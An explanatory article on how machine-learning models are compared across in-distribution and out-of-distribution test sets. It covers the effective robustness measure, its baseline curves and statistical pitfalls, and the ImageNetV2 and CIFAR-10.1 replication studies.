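# In-Distribution Benchmarks, Out-of-Distribution Performance and the Measurement of Effective Robustness

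## In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

An in-distribution test scores a machine-learning model on examples from the same source as its training data. An out-of-distribution test scores the model on the same task with examples from a different source, such as another hospital, country or camera. Developers mostly compare models by in-distribution tests, but users often apply those models out of distribution, so it matters whether improvements in in-distribution accuracy carry over. Researchers devised effective robustness to address part of that question. It measures how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy is above the level expected from its in-distribution accuracy. Most of the founding experiments, between 2019 and 2023, used image classifiers, which are programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Later work has also examined language models.

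### Training sets, test sets and benchmarks

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of examples with the right answers attached. For a wildlife classifier, each example is a photograph with a label naming the animal. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Since a model could do well on these examples by memorising them, the developer keeps back a separate test set and measures the model's accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. Many projects also keep a validation set to choose between versions of a model before the final test.

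In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) distinguish a task from a learning problem. A task, such as classifying animals, can be stated without any data, whereas a learning problem consists of one dataset and one way of scoring. They call a learning problem a benchmark when people treat it as an indicator of progress on a task. Benchmarks usually have a public leaderboard.

A test score by itself describes only the examples in the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give conditions that together make the score a fair estimate of how the model would do on new examples. The test data must be independent of the model, drawn independently from a single distribution, and large enough in number. A distribution here means all the examples a source can yield and how often each occurs. The estimate holds only for further draws from that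 distribution.

### Camera traps at old and new sites

Camera traps are fixed cameras in the wild that take a photograph when something warm or moving passes. Ecologists commonly train a classifier on photographs from existing traps and then use it on photographs from new ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, includes a benchmark based on this practice. It has 203,029 photographs from 323 traps in several countries, and the model has to name the species or report an empty frame. The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 traps. The in-distribution test set has 8,154 photographs taken by those same traps on other days, and the out-of-distribution test set has 42,791 photographs from 48 traps not used in training.

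The test photographs from the familiar traps are in-distribution (ID) data, meaning data collected from the same source and in the same way as the training data. The photographs from the 48 new traps are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data for the same task collected from a different source or in a different way. The difference between ID and OOD data is the distribution shift, which for camera traps includes changes in light, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and how often each species walks past.

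Koh and colleagues write this down by treating each trap *d* as a domain with its own distribution P_d. The training distribution is then a mixture,

P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d,

where q_d is the share of the data that comes from trap *d*, and the test distribution is another mixture with different shares. If the test traps all had a share of zero in training, the problem is one of domain generalisation. If every test trap appeared in training but the proportions have changed, it is a subpopulation shift. A model can therefore meet a shift without leaving familiar ground, for instance when a trap that supplied very few training photographs becomes the one that matters.

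Experimenters partly decide where ID ends and OOD begins. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, an earlier study of twenty camera traps, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained on photographs from even days and tested on photographs from odd days at the same sites. Splitting the photographs at a single date would have introduced a change of season, and with it different vegetation and animals.

### Natural and synthetic shifts

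Photographs from a new camera trap introduce a natural shift, because nobody has altered them. In a synthetic shift, researchers deliberately modify existing examples, for instance by adding noise or blur, simulating fog, or changing pixels by tiny amounts calculated to mislead the model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) counts a shift as natural if the images are unmodified, even if researchers picked them because a particular classifier got them wrong.

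Researchers can define synthetic shifts exactly and apply them to any image, which lets them study a single change, such as blur, in isolation. Natural shifts combine many changes that no one can fully specify, but they are closer to the conditions in which models are used. Researchers have to test whether a model that remains accurate on artificially blurred images also remains accurate on images from a new site.

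### Scores, order and gains

People who ask whether a benchmark result "carries over" may have any of three questions in mind: whether the score stays the same on new data, whether the models keep their order, or whether a gain in the ID score brings a gain in the OOD score, and of what size. The answers can differ. Take four invented models and four invented groups of new sites, with accuracy in per cent:

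| Model | Old sites (ID) | Forest | Desert | Coast | Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 62 | 61 | 68 | 85 |
| C | 85 | 68 | 62 | 62 | 80 |
| D | 90 | 74 | 63 | 74 | 70 |

In the forest every model loses between 16 and 20 points, but their order stays the same, and each point gained at the old sites corresponds to a gain of 1.2 points in the forest. The ID test is therefore enough to pick the best model, but an ecologist who expected 90 per cent accuracy could not rely on it. The order also stays the same in the desert, but a 20-point gain at the old sites corresponds to a gain of only 3 points there. On the coast, gains mostly carry over, since D beats A by 24 points, but C does worse than B despite its higher ID score. On the island the order is reversed, but the average of the four models is 81.25, the same as at the old sites, so a report of average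 scores alone would show no change.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models, on a scale from −1 to 1. The most common form, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) for *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. B and C each move by one place between the old sites and the coast, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The old sites have a correlation of −1 with the island and 1 with both the forest and the desert. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of gains, so the forest and the desert get the same value even though the same improvement at the old sites corresponds to eight times as large a gain in the forest as in the desert.

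A score may also fall because the new examples are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts heads of wheat. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and even a model trained on such a region would miss more heads there. To isolate the harm caused by the shift, one would compare two models on the same new data, one trained on the old source and one trained at least partly on the new. This requires many labelled examples from the new source, which are usually lacking. For the camera traps, Koh and colleagues settled for comparing old sites with new ones, reasoning that randomly allocating so many traps should make both groups about equally hard.

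### Spurious features

Spurious features can produce an order like the one on the island. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but elsewhere fails to predict it or predicts the opposite. The standard example is a cow on a beach. Beery and colleagues published the output of a commercial recognition service for several photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, grass becomes evidence for the label "cow" and sand becomes evidence against it.

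A casual observer may not see the clue. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of a marking that one hospital puts on its X-rays and that happens to correlate with a certain disease. A model that has learned to rely on the marking could miss the disease at a hospital that does not use it.

Fixed cameras are prone to this sort of error because each photographs the same background for months. If one trap photographs mostly bobcats, a model can learn to predict "bobcat" from the rocks and bushes there. This works just as well in an ID test at the same trap, so a developer can raise the ID score by making the model better at remembering backgrounds. That improvement doesn't help at a new site, and it lowers accuracy if similar rocks appear where coyotes pass.

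### Two reasons for a higher OOD score

Model B scores 62 in the forest. Suppose two teams try to improve it. The first team's model E scores 85 at the old sites and 68 in the forest. The second team's model F scores 80 at the old sites, no better than B, and also 68 in the forest. Both teams can report a gain of six points on OOD data.

Model E has become better at the task in general. It distinguishes a fox from a dog more reliably wherever the picture comes from, and its forest score matches that of model C, which has the same ID accuracy. Model F has become less sensitive to the shift. It recognises no more animals at the old sites, but its accuracy drops less when the site changes. Both models have a raw OOD score of 68, so this difference is not visible in that score. Taori and colleagues describe ID accuracy as a confounder, meaning that it influences the OOD score and so obscures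 the effect of other factors.

Effective robustness is the distance between a model's OOD score and the OOD score that ordinary models reach at the same ID accuracy. Subtracting the OOD score from the ID score does not measure this. The drop in the forest shrinks from 20 points for model A to 16 for model D, though all four models lie on the same straight line and none has any special resistance to the change of site. An ecologist who needs a classifier for the forest next month may not care whether it is E or F, but a researcher who wants to know whether a technique protects against shift does, because E's success is not evidence of such protection.

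### Shift, test-set reuse and leakage

A model can also do worse on new data without any shift if the original test was flawed, for example because the test set was used repeatedly. As Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains, once a team changes its model in response to a test score, the model is no longer independent of the test data. A developer who tries 200 versions and keeps the one with the highest score has partly selected for luck on those photographs, and that luck will not recur on new photographs, even from the same traps. This form of overfitting can make the public score keep rising while the model gets no better.

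Another fault is leakage, where test examples, or near copies of them, get into the training data. Camera traps take photos in bursts, and the frames of one burst often show the same animal in almost the same pose. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that in an early version of the *WILDS* camera-trap data, some bursts had frames in both the training set and the ID test set. Such leakage inflates the ID score but not the OOD score, so the shift looks more damaging than it is.

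Training data can also leak into an OOD test. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, built a test of British wildlife classifiers from a citizen-science archive with a separate origin from the training data, but 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate images were byte-identical to images in the training archive. Fergus removed every burst that contained one and reported separate results for contributors with no overlapping images. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes similar precautions for African wildlife. Its three OOD datasets had supplied no training images, but a search for near-duplicates still flagged 7,042 candidates, all of which were false alarms.

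Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the possible causes in one line. Let L_S be a model's error on the original test set S, and L_D its expected error over the whole distribution D behind that test set. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its distribution. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of fitting the model to the test set. The middle bracket is the effect of the distribution shift. The last is sampling error, which for a test set of 10,000 images is about one percentage point either way at 95 per cent confidence. Only L_S and L_S′ are observable, so results from a single model can't show how much of the rest of the difference comes from test-set reuse and how much from the shift. Comparing many models helps, because if reuse were the main cause,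 one would expect the more recent models to lose the most accuracy, since they were developed after more rounds of tuning.

### Models with more than one kind of training data

The wildlife classifiers described so far each learned from one training set. Many current models are instead pretrained on a large general collection, and a developer then chooses how to apply them. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data from a particular task. For example, Fergus took an open classifier of European wildlife and trained it further on 42,719 image crops in 28 British classes. A zero-shot model is a pretrained model applied to a task without any training on that task's data. It might compare a photograph with the phrases "a badger" and "a fox" and return the closer match. For a fine-tuned model, "in-distribution" normally refers to the fine-tuning data. The term applies only loosely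 to a zero-shot model, because none of its training data came from the benchmark that counts as ID for the models it is compared with.

"Out of distribution" is hard to define for a model trained on much of the web. Outsiders often don't know what data the model was trained on, and, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*, those data may already contain the distortions that are meant to be new to it in a test. Such a model also learns in several stages from different data, so an input can be unfamiliar relative to one stage and familiar relative to another. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines the term separately for each stage.

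## How effective robustness is calculated

To calculate a model's effective robustness, researchers need to know what OOD accuracy to expect at its ID accuracy. There is rarely an ordinary model with exactly that ID accuracy, so Taori and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2020, fit a curve through many ordinary models and read the expected value off it. They write this baseline curve as β(x), where x is an ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is

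ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

A model on the curve has a ρ of zero, and a model above it has a positive ρ. Most of the difficulties with the measure come from β.

### Fitting the baseline curve

The original study took its ID test from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One of its OOD tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues had gathered by imitating ImageNet's original procedure.

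Taori and colleagues first classed 78 of their 204 models as "standard", meaning that they were trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and without any technique meant to improve robustness. They excluded models with such a technique or extra training data from the fit, because those are the models to be evaluated against the curve.

They then scored every standard model on both tests and transformed each accuracy p with the logit function,

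logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. At 80 per cent accuracy the odds are 4 and the logit is ln 4, or 1.39. On this new scale the models fall close to a straight line, and a linear fit gives its slope a and intercept b:

logit(acc_OOD) ≈ a · logit(acc_ID) + b.

The inverse function, logit⁻¹(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns a value on the line back into an accuracy. The baseline curve is therefore

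β(x) = logit⁻¹(a · logit(x) + b),

and ρ comes out in ordinary percentage points.

Each curve holds for only one pair of tests. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports the values obtained for a and b. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a is 0.9225 and b is −0.4896, so an ordinary model with 90 per cent on ImageNet should get about 82.3 per cent on ImageNetV2. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten categories, and its later replication CIFAR-10.1, a is 0.8318 and b is −0.4736, so 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 79.5 per cent on CIFAR-10.1.

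### Logit and probit transforms

A straight line can fit the raw accuracies over a short range. In the invented camera-trap table, the four forest scores lie exactly on the line OOD = 1.2 · ID − 34. But for a weak classifier with an ID accuracy of 25 per cent, the same line predicts an OOD accuracy of −4 per cent. Accuracies must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so the relation between two tests has to curve if the models range from very bad to very good.

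Percentage points are also an uneven measure of progress. A model that goes from 50 to 55 per cent gets rid of a tenth of its errors, while one that goes from 90 to 95 per cent gets rid of half. The logit transform stretches the two ends of the scale and so gives the second improvement more weight. The probit transform does much the same. It is

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

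| Accuracy | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2.20 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Probit | −1.28 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 2.33 |

Recht and colleagues compared plots with and without the probit transform for models whose accuracies spanned 60 percentage points. With the transform, a line fit all the models well, and its uncertainty band was much narrower than without it. Andreassen and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, a line explained 98.4 per cent of the variation in raw accuracies, 99.5 per cent after the probit transform and 99.6 per cent after the logit. Both transforms cut the unexplained variation by roughly 70 per cent, and there is little reason in these data to prefer one to the other.

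### A worked example

Taori and colleagues explain the measure with two hypothetical models, which have nothing to do with the wildlife classifiers that carried the same letters earlier. Model A scores 80 per cent on the ID test and 75 per cent on the OOD test. Model B scores 90 and 76 per cent. To calculate ρ one also needs a baseline, so suppose that the ordinary models gave

logit(β) = 0.9 · logit(x) − 0.4.

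For model A, logit(0.80) is 1.386. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.4 gives 0.848, and the inverse logit of 0.848 is 0.700. An ordinary model with A's ID accuracy would therefore score 70.0 per cent on the OOD test. A scores 75, so its ρ is +5.0 points.

Model B has an in-distribution accuracy of 90 per cent, and logit(0.90) is 2.197. The line maps this to 1.577, which converts to an expected OOD accuracy of 82.9 per cent. B's actual OOD accuracy is 76 per cent, so its ρ is −6.9 percentage points.

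B's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but A has the higher effective robustness because its accuracy drops by only five points from ID to OOD, while an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy drops by ten. With the real ImageNetV2 curve from Andreassen and colleagues, effective robustness would be about +6.2 for A and −6.3 for B, so the result does not depend on the invented baseline.

### Relative robustness

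A positive ρ is not enough on its own, because a model can gain one by becoming less accurate. Suppose an ordinary model has 90 per cent ID accuracy and 82.9 per cent OOD accuracy. If its answers on a randomly chosen ninth of all images are replaced with wrong ones, its ID accuracy falls to 80.0 per cent and its OOD accuracy to 73.7 per cent. The invented baseline predicts only 70.0 per cent OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the altered model has a ρ of +3.7.

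Taori and colleagues therefore add a measure they call relative robustness. Let f be a model and f′ the version of it that a researcher has changed in the hope of making it more robust. The relative robustness of f′ is

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f).

The sabotaged model has a τ of −9.2 points, which reveals the sabotage. Real techniques can also combine a positive ρ with a negative τ. Among versions of ResNet-50, a standard network, adversarial training (training on images with small, deliberately misleading changes) gave an average ρ of +4.3 and an average τ of −8.5 on a test with video frames.

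A positive τ is not enough either. If a team replaces an ordinary model at 80 and 70.0 per cent with another ordinary model at 90 and 82.9 per cent, τ is +12.9 but ρ is still zero. The improvement comes only from being better at the task, like model E's gain in the forest. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful robustness technique should have both a positive ρ and a positive τ.

The two measures are connected. If x and x′ are the ID accuracies before and after the change, the definitions give

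τ(f′) = [β(x′) − β(x)] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)].

The bracket with β is the OOD gain that the change in ID accuracy would bring to an ordinary model, and the bracket with ρ is the change in effective robustness. The rule that τ and ρ should both be positive can be met even when a model loses effective robustness. Suppose model A, which has a ρ of +5.0, is trained further and ends at 90 per cent ID and 84 per cent OOD accuracy. Then τ is +9.0 and ρ is +1.1, so A meets the rule but has lost most of its effective robustness. To show how a technique changed effective robustness, researchers need to report ρ before and after applying it.

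### Which models, transform and labels

The value of ρ depends on which models are in the baseline. If Taori and colleagues had included the models with extra training data, some of which lie above the line, the line would have moved up and those models would have received a lower ρ. What counts as an "ordinary" model also changes over time. A baseline of models trained only on ImageNet was natural in 2020, but most developers now start from models pretrained on much larger collections. For models with several sources of training data, later researchers have fitted baselines to more than one ID test at once.

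The ordinary models must also cover a wide range of accuracies, which is why Andreassen and colleagues added several very simple, low-scoring classifiers to theirs. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, had only 24 small image classifiers, with ID accuracies between 82.5 and 89.3 per cent. Some were fine-tuned versions of a pretrained model, and others were new models trained to copy its attention maps, which record which parts of an image the model combines. In one matched pair, the fine-tuned model's residual was 0.018 lower than the copying model's on the probit scale when all 24 models formed the baseline, and 0.084 lower when Ponnock left all the copying models out of it. Ponnock treats these fits as a sensitivity check because the range of accuracies is too narrow to determine the line reliably.

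The transform matters most when the curve is extrapolated beyond the accuracies of the models used to fit it. Suppose one ordinary model scores 50 per cent ID and 40 per cent OOD, another scores 80 and 70, and a new model scores 95 and 88. A line through the two ordinary models predicts an OOD accuracy for the new model of 85.0 per cent on raw accuracies, 89.7 per cent with the probit transform and 90.5 per cent with the logit. The new model's ρ is then +3.0, −1.7 or −2.5. Choosing logit instead of probit changes ρ by 0.8 points, which is large relative to the values that Taori and colleagues list for ImageNetV2, most of which lie between −1 and +1.

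A fair comparison also requires both tests to use the same categories. ObjectNet, an OOD test of household objects, shares only 113 categories with ImageNet, and those may be easier or harder than the other 887. Taori and colleagues therefore calculated the ID accuracy for ObjectNet on ImageNet photographs from the shared categories only. Their conclusions also held when they used full ImageNet accuracies. Matching is harder when two datasets define their categories differently. On YTBB-Robust, a test made from video frames, the models' results scattered more widely around the line, and Taori and colleagues suspect that poorly aligned categories are one reason.

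In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of Taori and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called it "rather cumbersome" to need a baseline from the accuracies of hundreds of models, but acknowledged that the accompanying code made this easier. The reviewer also doubted that the proposed adjustment for ID accuracy was the best one. For ImageNet-A, a test of photographs selected because a particular model had failed on them, the paper replaced the single line with a bent one, and it gave no rule for future datasets that did not fit. It also did not specify which model to use as the starting point for τ if the technique is an entirely new architecture.

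Another reviewer agreed that a straight line on the logit scale was not obviously the best choice, but said that it had predicted every tested benchmark except ImageNet-A and that future authors could be expected to check their own data before using it. The reviewer added that a poor fit might even be a good way to find an interesting new benchmark. This reply is reasonable for researchers with many models, but it is less helpful to a hospital with its own scans and three candidate models, which cannot use the ImageNet curve and has too few models to fit another. The fit itself used 78 models, far more than most users have. Even with many models, there may be no usable line. *Accuracy on the Line* reports weaker correlations for some synthetic shifts and for a benchmark of tissue images from different hospitals.

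### Sampling error

Every accuracy in the calculation is an estimate from a limited number of images, so Taori and colleagues drew a 99.5 per cent Clopper-Pearson confidence interval around each one. For a model that gets k of n images right, the lower end is the true accuracy at which the probability of getting k or more right would be 0.25 per cent. The upper end is the true accuracy at which the probability of getting k or fewer right would be 0.25 per cent. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so it also works for small tests and for accuracies near 0 or 100 per cent.

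The intervals are wide compared with many reported values of ρ. With 10,000 OOD images and an accuracy of 75 per cent, a 95 per cent interval extends about 0.85 points either way. An ID accuracy of 80 per cent on 50,000 images is uncertain by about 0.35 points. The invented baseline rises by nearly 1.2 points per ID point there, so this adds about 0.4 points of uncertainty to the prediction. Together, the two sources leave ρ uncertain by roughly 0.9 points, even if the baseline is exactly right. That is small enough to distinguish Model A's +5.0 clearly from zero, but too large to distinguish a ρ of +0.5. One of the video tests had only 1,109 images, which makes the OOD score alone uncertain by about 2.5 points.

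These figures somewhat overstate the problem when all the models are tested on the same images. If the 10,000 images happen to be easy, the ordinary models also score higher, which raises the baseline, so much of the sampling error cancels out. A better way to compare two models directly is to resample the images and recalculate both scores on each sample, as Ponnock did with 10,000 resamples.

Taori and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the baseline by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of models at random from the standard ones, allowing repeats, fitted the line again, and did this 1,000 times. The spread of these lines gives a 95 per cent band around the original. The band is probably too narrow, because the procedure treats every model as an independent observation when many of the standard models are larger and smaller versions of the same few architectures. Bootstrapping also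 can't detect whether the baseline includes the wrong sort of model, since every resample comes from the same collection.

### Noise in the ID score

Random errors in the OOD scores scatter the points up and down, and with enough models they average out. Random errors in the ID scores do lasting damage, because they make the fitted line too flat. Fontanari and Santos (2026), in *The Same Problem by Different Names*, derive the size of this effect, known as regression dilution, for clinical and biological data, but the mathematics is general. If the true slope is a, the true ID values of the models have variance σ², and the noise in measuring them has variance δ², then the fitted slope tends towards

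a · σ² / (σ² + δ²).

The fitted line still passes through the average point, so the intercept shifts as well. When the spread of the true values is ten times that of the noise, the slope is only about 1 per cent too small, as simulations in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values (2024)* confirm. The ratio is about that high, or higher, for a wide range of models on a large ID test. But if the true ID accuracies have a standard deviation of one point and the noise has a standard deviation of half a point, the fitted slope is 1 / 1.25, or 80 per cent, of the true slope.

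If the true slope is 1, a model that follows the true trend exactly and has a real ID accuracy two points above the average would receive a ρ of +0.4 on average. A model two points below the average would receive −0.4, so noise alone would make the better models look slightly robust. The flatter fitted line still predicts well for another model drawn from the same group and measured with the same noise, but researchers often apply the baseline to new models that are better than any in the group.

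Fontanari and Santos discuss two kinds of correction. One divides the fitted slope by σ² / (σ² + δ²), which requires an estimate of the noise. Test accuracies provide one, since the sampling variance of an accuracy p on n images is about p(1 − p)/n. The other, Deming regression, allows for errors in both variables and requires the ratio of the error variances.

### The same value at low and high accuracy

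The baseline is straight on the logit scale, but ρ is a difference in percentage points, so the same ρ can correspond to different distances on the logit scale depending on a model's accuracy. Taori and colleagues list a ResNet-50 trained on blurred images with an ImageNet accuracy of 31.9 per cent and a ρ of +1.3 on ImageNetV2. By ρ, it ranks above a much larger network trained with the help of 300 million additional images, which has an accuracy of 88.3 per cent and a ρ of +1.1.

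On the curve of Andreassen and colleagues, ordinary models with these two ID accuracies would score about 23 and 80 per cent on ImageNetV2. The blur-trained model's advantage is therefore about one in 59 of the errors an ordinary model would make, and the larger network's is about one in 18. The maximum possible ρ also shrinks as ID accuracy approaches 100 per cent. On the invented baseline, it is almost +60 for a model with 50 per cent ID accuracy and +2.3 for one with 99 per cent.

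Researchers can avoid part of this by leaving the residual on the transformed scale, as Ponnock does, but few readers can picture the resulting unit. Otherwise, they need to report the ID and OOD accuracies beside each ρ. Two values of ρ are easiest to compare when the models have similar ID accuracy.

### A residual from a trend

Statistically, ρ is a residual, the part of a score that the trend does not account for. It cannot be used on its own to tell why a model lies above the curve. The model may rely less on spurious features, its training data may have included images similar to those in the OOD test or some of the test images themselves, or it may have scored well by chance.

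The cause of a model's ρ may also lie entirely in its ID accuracy. Suppose that near-duplicate photographs leak from the ID test into a model's training set and raise its ID accuracy from 80 to 83 per cent, while its OOD accuracy stays at 70. The invented baseline now predicts an OOD accuracy of 73.6 per cent, so ρ falls from zero to −3.6, although the model handles the shift as well as before. To find out what causes a model's ρ, researchers must change one ingredient at a time, such as the training data, and measure ρ again.

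### Other ways to adjust for ID accuracy

The simplest alternative is the raw drop, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. Another is the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy. Neither requires a baseline. The table shows both measures for models A and B and for two ordinary models that lie exactly on the invented baseline.

| Model | ID (%) | OOD (%) | Drop (points) | Ratio | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
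| A | 80 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 0.94 | +5.0 |
| B | 90 | 76.0 | 14.0 | 0.84 | −6.9 |
| Ordinary | 80 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 90 | 82.9 | 7.1 | 0.92 | 0 |

All three measures rank A above B. But the drop and the ratio also make the better of the two ordinary models look more robust, just as the drop did for model D in the forest. This bias is reversed on shifts where each additional ID point adds less than one OOD point. There, the drop grows as models improve, so the better model looks more fragile.

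Ponnock's study shows that the ratio and the residual from a fitted line can give opposite results. Ponnock calls the ratio "effective robustness" but notes that the older definition differs. Across 15 models that learned to copy attention maps, the ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of +0.978. When Ponnock recalculated the result as a residual, the correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on the baseline. Longer training had raised OOD accuracy, but by less than the rise in ID accuracy predicted. Two of three comparisons between fine-tuned and copying models also changed sign. Readers of recent papers therefore need to check which formula the term refers to.

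In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) use residuals differently, to test whether other measurements, such as accuracy on artificially corrupted images, help predict OOD accuracy once ID accuracy is known. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. For each pair, they fitted a line predicting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and calculated the rank correlation between the residuals and each of the other measurements. The correlations, averaged over the pairs, indicated that most of the measurements added little to the prediction.

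This method doesn't require deciding which models are ordinary, because it fits the line to all of them. As a result, the residuals for each pair average zero, so they can rank the models within a group but can't show whether the whole group is unusually robust. Many of the 172 pairs also had no clear linear trend. If the fitted line is flat, subtracting it lowers every model's OOD accuracy by the same amount, so the residuals rank the models just as raw OOD accuracy does.

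In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting for ID accuracy reversed the ranking of two models. They tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with increasing amounts of snow, fog, cartoon style and other changes. Their main score is the total rise in a model's error over all strengths of a change, divided by the same total for AlexNet, an early neural network. This is a form of raw drop, so lower is better. DeiT3 scored 0.61 and ConvNeXt 0.69. But ConvNeXt had higher ID accuracy, and it came out ahead of DeiT3 after they subtracted the OOD accuracy predicted by a linear fit on ID accuracy.

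They also asked whether larger models are more robust, or only more accurate in general. For this they calculated a partial correlation, which removes the linear influence of ID accuracy from both model size and OOD accuracy and then correlates what is left. With S for size, O for OOD accuracy and I for ID accuracy, it is

r_SO·I = (r_SO − r_SI · r_OI) / √((1 − r_SI²)(1 − r_OI²)),

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three. For the DeiT3 family the result was −0.358. Larger versions had higher OOD accuracy, but no higher than their ID accuracy would predict, and Dünkel and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from better ID accuracy and not from the number of parameters.

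The conclusion rests on a narrow comparison, because little variation in model size remains once ID accuracy is held fixed. DeiT3 comes in five sizes, and ImageNet accuracy rises with each, from 81.3 to 85.1 per cent. A partial correlation also has no unit, so unlike ρ, it does not estimate how many points of OOD accuracy a larger model would gain or lose.

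## Repeating a benchmark with new data

A baseline curve is useful only if accuracy on one test predicts accuracy on another. A basic check is to rebuild a benchmark's test set by the same method and score the same models on the copy. If the copy were perfect, the new images would be in-distribution, and each model's score would change only through sampling error. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which developers had used for almost ten years, and produced CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

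### How the new test sets were built

The images in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million very small images filed under about 75,000 search keywords. Each of the ten classes is therefore a mixture of narrower ones, and the most common keyword in the class "airplane" is "stealth bomber". Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword, then collected new images from the 25 most common keywords of each class in the original proportions. One author chose candidates using the instructions given to the original student labellers, and another reviewed them. They removed near-duplicates and kept about 2,000 images. They ran no classifier on the images while collecting them, so existing models could not influence the choice.

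For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues replicated the validation set, because most papers report accuracy on it. Almost all of its photographs came from the website Flickr. The researchers searched Flickr for each category, mostly among photographs from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release, and obtained 208,145 candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then viewed grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given category, such as English foxhound. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it.

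The grids also contained original ImageNet photographs, so Recht and colleagues could measure how often the same workers ticked them. For each category, they sorted the original photographs into five bands by this selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. They checked all 10,000 new images by hand and replaced unsuitable ones. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, so they replaced some with photographs of live sharks.

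### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2, and every one lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the losses ranged from 2.9 to 15.4 points. On ImageNet the neural networks lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
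| CIFAR-10 | Weakest model | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Straight lines fitted to the raw accuracies were

new = 1.69 · old − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and
new = 1.11 · old − 20.2 for ImageNet.

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the slopes were 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. A gain of ten points on the old CIFAR-10 test therefore corresponded to a gain of about 17 on the new one.

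The order of the models hardly changed. The ranks in the published tables give a Spearman correlation of 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.997 for ImageNet. The largest move among the 67 ImageNet models was five places. Of the 2,211 pairs of those models, 39 changed order, as did 25 of the 561 pairs on CIFAR-10. Every pair that changed order had been within 0.8 points of each other on the old test.

### Evidence against test-set reuse

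If test-set reuse were the main cause of the drops, the more recent models, which also tend to score higher, should have lost the most, and the slope would be below 1. For example, if half of every point gained had come from tuning to the old test images, a ten-point gain on the old test would bring only five points on the new one, and the slope would be 0.5. Both measured slopes are above 1, so the gains on the old tests carried over fully to the new ones.

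The slope cannot rule out every form of overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would lower the line without changing its slope. A slope above 1 in percentage points is also easy to get when the new test is harder, because the gap between the two tests has to close as accuracy nears 100 per cent. Andreassen and colleagues later fitted slopes for these two pairs of tests on the logit scale, and both were below 1, so mild overfitting could have gone unnoticed.

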